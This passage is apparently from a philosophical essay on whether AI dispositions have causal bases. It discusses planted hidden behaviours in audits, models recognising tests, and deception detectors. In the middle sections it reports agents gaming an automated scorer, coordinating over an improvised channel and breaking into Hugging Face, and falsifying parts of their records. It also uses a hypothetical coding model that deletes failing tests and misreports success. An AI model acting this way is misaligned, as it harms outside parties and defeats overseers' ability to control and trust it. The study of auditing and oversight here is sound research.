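Many researchers avoid this by allowing only simple definitions, such as directions. This is a reasonable start, but some small networks store information in ways that no single direction captures. A better reply, from Geiger and colleagues, is that a good explanation should predict what the network does with inputs nobody has tried. If a network really compares the two pairs, it should still do so when we replace faces with arrows. A contrived definition that fits the tested inputs gives us no reason to expect this. Their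 reply gives us a way to choose between rival explanations, though it doesn't guarantee that only one will remain.

The complete weights remain a causal basis for the network's dispositions whichever algorithm we attribute to the network. The choice of algorithm does affect claims to have found a particular part of that basis. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5 per cent of cases, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method could establish. Typically, researchers had shown that changing some component changes the behaviour, and then called that component "the" circuit for the behaviour.

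This percentage is rough. Language models did most of the labelling, and the figure drops to 47 per cent if we excuse conventional phrases. Joshi and colleagues also stress that the percentage measures wording and doesn't show that the findings are false.

They hold that calling a component necessary means claiming that a particular answer would have been different without it, and that such claims are largely unverifiable at present. That seems a little too pessimistic for a network with reproducible calculations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same seed and change only the component. But the researcher still has to decide what to replace the component with, such as zero, its average value or its value for another prompt, and the answer may depend on that choice.

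## Audits and incidents as evidence of hidden dispositions

Auditors of an AI model try to find out whether it is disposed to do things its developers did not intend. If they find nothing, either the model has no such disposition or they have missed it, and we can't tell which from the result alone. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss a disposition by planting one in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it.

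### Planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 unwelcome behaviours in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, but others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, may appear only when a related subject comes up.

They planted each behaviour in two ways. The demonstration models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The document models learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had displayed it. During the audits, every model's instructions identified it as PRISM-4 but didn't mention the behaviour.

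Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. They used either supervised training, which gives the model examples of answers that reveal nothing, or a method called KTO, which also gives it confessions as examples to avoid. KTO reduced confessions more. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

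The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives some of the success rates over all 56 models.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
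| Text completion (the model continues raw text outside the chat format), with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the model writes the user's next message), with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the auditor writes the start of the model's answer), with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
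| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many different prompts for the technique and returned all the results. Text completion, user sampling and prefilling were no better than ordinary chat until the helper supplied these varied prompts. This makes sense if the auditor's main difficulty was finding the right stimulus, since a model that favours one country will not show it in a conversation about cooking.

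The choice of stimuli also explains why the Petri summaries helped with some behaviours and not others. With ordinary chat, the auditor discovered a planted concern with animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, it discovered the concern with animal welfare in 37 and the deference in 41. Petri's long conversations may bring out deference, but its standard scenarios mostly offer opportunities for serious sabotage.

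Tools that examine or change a model's activations helped less. On document models with supervised training against confessions, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On demonstration models, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good clues without helping the audit, because the auditor used the tool too little, mistook noise for evidence, or couldn't work out what the clues meant.

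How the researchers planted a behaviour affected audit success the most. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits of document models given supervised training against confessions, and in 82.6 per cent of audits of those given KTO. Since the tool's overall rate was 58.0 per cent, its average on the demonstration models must have been about 31 per cent. Both groups of models had the same 14 behaviours, so roughly the same disposition can be easy or hard to find depending on how it got into the weights.

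The researchers knew exactly which change in the weights had produced each behaviour, because they had stored the change separately before adding it to the original model. The auditor still missed most of the behaviours in the demonstration models. All 56 models in the benchmark have a planted behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often an auditor with ten guesses would report one in a model that has none.

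Dispositions that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. A planted behaviour comes from a short, narrow round of training, which can leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple methods recovered some of the text used to train document models. A disposition that developed gradually over months of broad training might not leave such distinctive traces. But nobody deliberately trains an ordinary model not to confess that it flatters people, which might make that disposition easier to find. The success rates for planted behaviours differ so much that we can't use any one of them to estimate how many natural dispositions auditors miss.

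### When the model recognises the test

Suppose a model writes secure code whenever its prompt contains signs of a test, and otherwise inserts a flaw. It would pass ten thousand tests that contained such signs. Those tests would support the conditional "if someone tested this model, it would write secure code", but not "if a customer used this model, it would write secure code". The disposition to insert flaws doesn't show in the tests because its stimulus, a prompt without signs of a test, is absent, not because anything masks it. The wine glass in the cupboard likewise stays whole because nothing strikes it.

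Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise tests. It's a problem only if it affects what the model does. To check, we can give the model the same task with and without the signs of a test. Someone with the weights can also try to suppress the direction in the activations that represents whether the prompt looks like a test. If the model then behaves worse, and suppressing an unrelated direction has no such effect, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

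Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that some tests are easy to recognise. They asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, were likely to come up in real use. The larger and newer models mostly rated the MASK prompts implausible, and far less plausible than prompts that software developers had actually written. When asked what job a prompt's author probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered "AI safety researcher" for the MASK prompts but seldom for the real ones.

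Smith and colleagues point out that a model may not assess whether a prompt is realistic until asked. Their results show that these models can distinguish realistic prompts from unrealistic ones, but not that they do so during a test or that it affects their behavior.

Bad behaviour in a test can be misleading too. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all the documents were secure, and added descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK counts this as dishonest, but it reads like a scene from a novel, and a novelist doesn't lie by writing a liar's dialogue. So we can't conclude from this response that Gemini would hide a real breach from a user.

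### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one task with tools and, in some cases, several days to finish. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered that they could exchange messages through a shared internal service.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model and about 5 per cent copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's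 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

Nobody had planted this behaviour. Each agent had instructions to use one particular flaw, but some of the flaws could not be exploited, so some tasks were impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how it worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer in their reasoning and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An AI model classified the agents' reasoning, and METR did not have time to check the results carefully.

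Some of what the agents did can't be due to the message board. The first agent to leave a message had no messages to imitate. In its August 2026 technical account, OpenAI reports that agents had already left notes for one another during training in May. That month, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed used a stranger's exposed credentials to search Hugging Face for it.

OpenAI also found a likely cause in the training. The models had sometimes received rewards after going outside the limits of a task, and this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this led some of them to improvise their own channels when the tool was missing, a habit that training then reinforced.

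Whether an agent used the board depended heavily on its task. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their number, they came up about 47 times as often as the others. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to use the board. It is therefore reasonable to say that the research model's weights disposed it to look for help and for ways round the rules when it was stuck on a task for a long time.

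It is much less clear that the weights disposed a solitary agent to attack Hugging Face. Suppose each of 1,000 identical agents has a 0.01 chance of starting an attack by itself and a 0.9 chance of joining one that others have started. If the agents can't communicate, we should expect about 10 attackers. If they can, at least one will almost certainly start an attack, and we should expect about 900 attackers, even though the weights are the same.

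The real figures look more like the second case. METR examined 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part until one of them confirmed a way in. The share then rose rapidly to over 90 per cent. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

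Messages also occasionally restrained the agents. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. METR also describes an agent that judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. But ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

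The group also did things that no member could have done alone. Some agents ran experiments for others to use, with results that would arrive only after their own run had ended. Several risked failing their own tasks to do this, sometimes after other agents had pressured them. Another agent's message is part of the stimulus if the disposition belongs to one agent, but the stored messages are part of the basis if it belongs to the whole group with its board, just as the stored text of a conversation helps dispose a chatbot to answer "Ana".

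The number of attackers alone is weak evidence of how strong the disposition was. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, and they may have had the same disposition to join an attack without ever encountering its stimulus. The 700 attackers are also not independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all had the same weights and many had read the same messages.

The best way to separate the two influences would be to rerun the research model on the same tasks with and without the board. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

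After the incident, OpenAI did test a different change, running a model with the instructions and surrounding program that customers get instead of the simpler set-up for research. According to the company's preliminary results from the same kind of test, this can reduce how often the model compromises infrastructure outside its task to less than a hundredth of the rate in the research set-up. The results suggest that the deployed system is much less disposed to break in than the research system, but not that the weights have changed. Anyone who ran the same weights in the simpler set-up could therefore expect the higher rate.

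To study the agents' reasoning, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, because the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read in full. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. Agents had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI's investigation and Hugging Face's own timeline support the broad account, so it is still fairly secure, but the classification of the agents' motives is less certain.

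### Checking a deception detector

Some researchers train detectors to catch deception before it leads to an incident. A detector is often a simple classifier that takes a model's activations and labels its output honest or deceptive. To test a detector, we need examples that we can label correctly. Smith and colleagues argue that we don't have enough such examples for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

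Much deceptive behaviour isn't strategic in this sense. A stick insect fools predators with its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door may make its owner think it needs the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on what she expects her opponent to believe. We can tell the cases apart by changing the audience. If the owner is obviously sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, it has probably learned a reflex.

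The distinction is harder to draw for a trained model. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications and received rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, and the monitor didn't detect this. The model could have written the same summaries whether it planned to deceive the monitor or had only acquired a habit of describing applicants of some nationalities more harshly.

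A model can also say something false without contradicting what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept this identity even after they told it to stop role-playing, although the same request almost always made it drop the characters from MASK. The researchers suspect that telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed its belief about what it was, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie.

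Some researchers follow Dennett in attributing a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. Ryle would have liked this approach. We can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does because we have a good idea of what it wants, but with a language model we are often unsure about both its beliefs and its goals.

The difficulty remains when researchers plant a lie. They can train a model on documents that assert a false claim and then train it to deny the claim. But they still have to check that the model believes the claim, and training it to deny the claim makes this harder to check by asking. The same problem affects the models in *AuditBench*. The researchers measured the planted behaviours, so we know the models have them, but we don't know whether a model that denies having one is hiding it or has only learned to give a certain answer to a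 certain kind of question.

The clearest labels come from models that write out their intention to deceive before they act. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident did this. They wrote about making the scorer believe they had followed the rules, and they chose their plans according to what they thought it would check. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The plans were more like the poker player's bluff than the opossum's reflex, because they depended on what the agents expected the scorer to believe.

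But if all our examples are of this kind, a detector could pass the test by recognising words about deception. It might miss a model that deceived people without writing down its plans. Smith and colleagues think current models can't do much complicated planning without writing it out, but expect this to change. They accept that a detector trained on simple cases might work on such a model, but object that nobody can currently test whether it does.

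A detector that reads activations also needs deceptive acts to have something in common inside the model. They might all involve one direction that is active whenever the model deceives someone, or each kind of deception might have a separate basis. In Blockhead, an extreme case, every deceptive reply would be a separate database entry, and nothing about how the entries are stored would mark them as deceptive. Smith and colleagues also give the less extreme example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another that then attacks. The program may choose each of these moves by searching through possible continuations, without representing the tactic. Every such move has a causal basis in the program, but a detector would have no "discovered attack" feature to find.

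## What alignment reasoning can infer from a causal basis

Suppose a company's coding model deletes the tests that a program fails whenever it can't fix the program, and then reports that everything works. Someone who wants to know how dangerous the model is might draw five conclusions:

1. Something in the model explains why it keeps doing this.
2. If it would do the same to a hospital's program, that is already true of its weights, even though no hospital has ever used it.
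3. Researchers could discover this by inspecting the weights.
4. The model has a goal, such as appearing successful.
5. The developers could remove the basis of the behaviour without making the model worse at programming.

For fixed weights, the premises that establish a causal basis support the first two of these five claims. The other three need further premises, which can be false even if all of the model's dispositions have causal bases.

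### Reliable behaviour

The first conclusion depends on the premises of causation and contribution, and both are true of a network on a computer. So when the model deletes the tests, part of the cause must be in the model.

However, the model's part may be less interesting than it looks. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He moves second against one and first against the other, and repeats each grandmaster's moves in the other game. Jones contributes by remembering and copying moves, but the skill belongs to the grandmasters.

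The coding model may likewise delete tests because its customer's instructions forbid it to hand over a program with a failing test. In that case, the weights may contribute only a general disposition to obey. We can check by removing the instruction and giving the model the same program. If it still deletes the tests, the weights explain more of the behavior.

### Harm that nobody has triggered

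The second conclusion also requires the causal basis to persist, which it does if the weights are fixed. The weights that would respond to a hospital's request next year are the ones on the server today. If the model then deletes the hospital's tests, it does so because the request supplied a stimulus that was missing before, not because the model turned bad in the meantime.

This conclusion is conditional, and the causal thesis gives us no reason to think the condition is met. A disposition to delete the hospital's tests would have a basis, but so would a disposition to leave them alone. We therefore can't conclude that a model's weights contain something harmful just because the model might have a hidden harmful disposition and every disposition has a basis. We would first need to show that the model has the harmful disposition.

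Philosophers who reject the causal thesis can accept much of the second conclusion. Ryle would have agreed that a glass is brittle before a stone hits it, and an object with a bare disposition also has it before showing it. But if the disposition has a basis in the weights, people can copy that basis. If the company installs the same weights on 1,000 servers with the same settings, every server has the disposition, so one deleted test is evidence about all of them, whereas a scratch on one glass is much weaker evidence about the next glass.

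Copying also makes rare dispositions important. Suppose the weights give the model a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting tests when it handles a certain kind of request. A tester who tries 1,000 such requests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a deletion. If the model's copies together handle 10 million such requests a day, we should expect about 100 deletions a day.

### Whether inspection could find it

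In one sense, the third conclusion follows too. If we know a network's weights and the other conditions that affect its output, we can find out what it would do with any prompt by running it. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of 20 tokens, and nobody could run more than a tiny fraction of them.

The conclusion is useful only if someone has a practical method for identifying the disposition from the weights. The causal thesis doesn't imply that such a method exists. Some theoretical results even show, under cryptographic assumptions, that someone could plant behaviour in a model so that no efficient test would detect it.

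Inspection sometimes succeeds. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe might pick up information that the model doesn't use, but Chalmers describes a further test. When the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the model chose moves that suited the altered board.

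The researchers knew in advance what to look for, since an Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each. There is no such list of the harmful things a coding model might be disposed to do. Chalmers points out that an ordinary probe has to be trained for a proposition chosen in advance, so it can't detect one that nobody anticipated. He would like a system that logs all of an AI system's beliefs and goals over time, but says no broad and reliable techniques for this exist yet. Most existing work is about belief or knowledge, and little is about goals.

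Researchers may find the right numbers but be unable to say what they mean. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, distinguishes between a rule that we need special tools to identify and a structure that guides behaviour but cannot be described in terms of meaning, even in principle. We could show that altering a structure of the second kind stops the model from deleting tests, but we might not know what to look for in the next model. Auditors also often miss planted behaviours, so an inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there.

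### A machine that answers from a table

Blockhead, Block's machine that looks up its replies, is a good test of the fourth conclusion, that the model has a goal. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A team of programmers records those in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random, and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

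The machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types within the hour. Block says it still "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He claims only that some mechanisms, such as looking up every reply, are too simple to count as intelligence. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms.

Block was writing about intelligence, but we can adapt his machine to goals. Suppose the programmers record what a con artist would say to get somebody's password. The machine would flatter one person, frighten another, and change the subject when a third became suspicious. The causal basis of its disposition to extract passwords is the stored conversations and the search program. The imagined con artist would have a goal, but the machine only looks up the next line. No part of it keeps track of whether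 it has the password yet or compares ways of getting it.

Real models can't work entirely like this. Even if a person could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each turn, their side of a ten-turn conversation could go 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, ways. A model with a trillion (10¹²) weights couldn't store a separate reply for each, so it has to use the same weights for many replies. The Othello model also did more than memorise. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when researchers trained the model without any games that began with one of them, it played games with that opening just as well as the others.

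This is a good reason to think that a language model's dispositions have overlapping causal bases. But different replies could depend on the same knowledge of grammar, or of how passwords work, without depending on the same goal. The fourth conclusion therefore needs a premise about what *kind* of basis the behaviour has.

### Evans's hundred sentences

In *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" stands for John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

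Two people might both understand all 100 sentences. One has memorised each sentence separately, as if from a phrasebook, so her understanding depends on 100 states. The other has 20 states, one for each name and predicate, and combines them. Both give the same answers when asked what the sentences mean. But according to Wright's *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project* (1986), an account like Evans's requires a theory of what a speaker knows to reflect the causal structure of the physical states that constitute her dispositions. On such an account, the two people need different theories.

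Evans distinguishes them by how they learn and forget. Suppose an injury makes each of them forget what "Fa" means. The first person may still understand the other 99 sentences. If the second person forgot because she lost the state for "a", she can't understand any of the ten sentences about John. If we introduce a new name, "k", for Mary, the second person can work out what it means from one or two sentences and then understand all ten sentences about Mary, while the first has to memorise all ten.

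Martin Davies turned this idea into a general condition, which Budding sets out. Suppose that several of a system's transitions from input to output follow a common pattern. Davies's condition is that the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. For Davies, a system that meets this condition has *tacit knowledge* of the rule behind the pattern, provided that its inputs and outputs have meanings and that inputs of the same kind share some property that makes the system process them in the same way.

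Davies thought that neural networks fail the last condition. A network's activations for "coffee" differ slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be nothing that all inputs about coffee have in common. Budding answers that inputs with similar meanings produce similar activations in language models, and that this is enough if later layers treat them alike.

Her main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early open model. They edited the weights of one middle layer so that the model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with a different city. The edit usually changed its answers to paraphrases of the prompt too, and mostly didn't affect its answers about unrelated facts. After one such edit, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the Eiffel Tower. In this respect, the model resembles the person with 20 states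 more than the one with the phrasebook.

But a basis that covers many situations may fail to cover another that seems obviously similar to us. Chalmers notes that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Models also seem to process "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Budding herself calls the evidence preliminary.

### Predicting what a model will do next

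Suppose the coding model has cheated on four kinds of task, and we want to know whether it will cheat on a fifth. If cheating on each kind of task has a separate basis, and the model is as likely as not to cheat on each kind, the probability that it will cheat on the fifth is still one half. If one basis covers all five, the model will cheat on the fifth as well.

We may not know which of these is right. Suppose that beforehand we consider them equally probable, and that a common basis for cheating, if there is only one, is as likely to be present as absent. The probability of seeing four kinds of cheating is then 1/2 with a common basis, but only 1/16 with separate ones. So after seeing them, we should think a common basis eight times as probable as separate ones. The probability that the model will cheat on the fifth kind of task is

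8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18,

or about 0.94.

This calculation ignores the possibility that separate habits occur together because they have the same source. Blockhead's replies are all separate entries in a table, but if we had read fifty of the con artist's lines, we could predict the tone and purpose of the next one fairly well, because the same team wrote them all. Our predictions would fail once the hour was over, because the team wrote no replies beyond that point. Correcting one entry would also leave the others unchanged.

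Training may play the same role as the team of programmers. If it rewarded the coding model separately for cheating on many kinds of task, the model might cheat on all of them without a common basis. We could then predict its behaviour well on tasks like those in training, but not on other tasks. A common basis would justify predictions about new situations that engage it, and about how retraining the model on one task will affect its behaviour on another. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that some models have partly shared bases.

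A common basis need not be a goal. The model might cheat on every kind of task because it has a general habit of writing whatever usually comes at the end of a finished job. To distinguish this habit from a goal of appearing successful, we could change what leads to success, for example by telling the model that the customer counts the tests and rejects any program with fewer than before. A model with the goal should then stop deleting tests and perhaps rewrite them so that they always pass, while a model with only the habit may keep deleting them.

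Even this test needs a premise about the model's beliefs, as does any argument from a model's behaviour to its motives. Block recounts an old objection to defining desires by behaviour, which is that someone who wants an ice cream cone will refuse the one you offer if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease. Similarly, a model that stops deleting tests may no longer aim to appear successful, or it may still have that aim but believe that the customer would notice the deletions.

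### Goals as patterns of behaviour

Many philosophers would say that we shouldn't look for the goal inside the model. According to dispositionalists, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent with them makes good enough sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that on both views a system can have goals without any particular internal structure, although some dispositionalists also require conscious experience.

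They give the example of a simulated village called Smallville, whose inhabitants are agents that use a language model to make plans. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident and asked what they would like to do at the party. It would be hard to explain why the agent had all these conversations without mentioning the party.

In this unusually simple case, we know where part of the basis is. The program stores a sentence stating the agent's goal in a text file and gives it to the language model when the agent makes plans. An interpretationist can agree that this sentence helps cause the behaviour and still deny that it is the goal. On this view, the goal consists in the pattern of behaviour, and the basis explains why the agent has that goal. Another agent with no such sentence in its file would have the same goal if its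 weights made it plan parties just as persistently. Prior and colleagues similarly distinguished fragility from the molecular bonding that underlies it.

An interpretationist of this kind may have to say that the con artist's machine does want passwords, at least for an hour. Block would think this as absurd as calling the machine intelligent. We can assess the fourth conclusion without deciding who is right, because the existence of a basis doesn't establish that there is a goal on either view. If a goal is a pattern of behaviour, establishing the pattern is enough to show that the model has the goal, and learning that the pattern has a basis adds no further evidence. If a goal has to be a special kind of internal state, the basis might be some other kind of state.

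In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether models' behaviour has the kind of pattern that interpretationists look for, although they study beliefs rather than goals. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will score higher. They asked 16 questions about each case, of which three were about how probable the answer was and 13 required a decision.

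Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability is above 20 per cent, or offered a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. At 20 per cent, the bet breaks even, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. In a third version, it might be told that missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm. A model with one steady belief about the patient should decide the same way in all three versions, provided it cares only about the average result.

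Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision j, they used the formula

log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z,

where βⱼ is positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more probable. They worked out z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The predictions stayed accurate even for an area and a wording that the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. They often needed a higher probability to act, for example, when the choice was described as a bet.

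This is good evidence that it is useful to describe the strongest models as having beliefs, at least in single decisions about one unknown fact. But the belief didn't belong to the weights alone. In a separate test of two models, about half the variation in the probabilities they gave for the same case depended on which reasoning they had written first. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief must also be a particular internal state. They calculated the number z from the outputs and didn't look for it in the activations. To apply Evans's test, someone would have to find a candidate for z inside the model, change it, and see whether all the answers shifted together.

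Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about goals. They think the most serious problem is that a small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with its having one steady goal. They suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent with its own goals, or that there might be a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. In the second case, a model that contradicts itself across conversations is sometimes lying.

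The second answer infers a hidden motive from behaviour, but the behaviour has another possible explanation. A model that aimed to please would give different answers to different users, but so would a model with many separate habits triggered by different words. We could compare the two explanations by rewording a prompt without changing what the user wants. If the model's behaviour still changes, the aim of pleasing the user doesn't explain the change. Goldstein and Levinstein say only that the idea is worth developing, and they conclude that whether language models have goals is an open question. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, which would favour the explanation by separate habits.

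### Removing the basis

The fifth conclusion needs the premise that the basis is separable, meaning that some change to the weights would remove something the bad behaviour depends on and leave everything the useful behaviour depends on. The model must also have no other way of producing the bad behaviour.

A common basis makes the first part of this harder. Suppose part of a network computes h, which measures how badly the user has misunderstood something. The network uses h both to correct users and to take advantage of them:

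tendency to correct = 3h, tendency to exploit = 1.5h.

If h is 2, these are 6 and 3. Setting h to 0 removes both, so the network no longer exploits its users but doesn't correct them either. If we change the 1.5 to 0 instead, the network stops exploiting its users but still corrects them. The two dispositions share most of their basis, but we can separate them at the last step. Since h is still there, a little further training might restore the connection. We have to find out by experiment whether a large network has a last step where we can do this.

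When dispositions have separate bases, we have to remove each basis individually. The person who memorised Evans's 100 sentences can forget "Fa" without losing anything else, but to make her forget everything about John, we would have to remove ten separate memories. Similarly, if the coding model has a separate habit of cheating for each kind of task, we can remove the habits we know about quite precisely, but the others will remain.

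The editing experiments give some idea of how separable facts are in practice. Budding warns that edits sometimes affect unrelated answers or fail to carry over to related ones. One possible reason is that the same units take part in many processes. Another is that several layers may do similar jobs, so the others can still produce the old behaviour after one is changed. Budding also describes work by Hase and colleagues (2023), who repeated Meng and colleagues' experiment and found that editing other places in the network worked about as well as editing where the original method had located the fact. So a successful edit doesn't prove that we have found where the basis was.

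We could remove the Smallville agent's goal of holding a party by deleting a sentence from a file, and the agent would otherwise work as before. But the weights would still dispose the language model to plan a party whenever such a sentence appeared. The coding model's developers would have to check whether it still programs as well as it did, whether it cheats in ways they hadn't tested, and whether other prompts or a little more training bring the old behaviour back.
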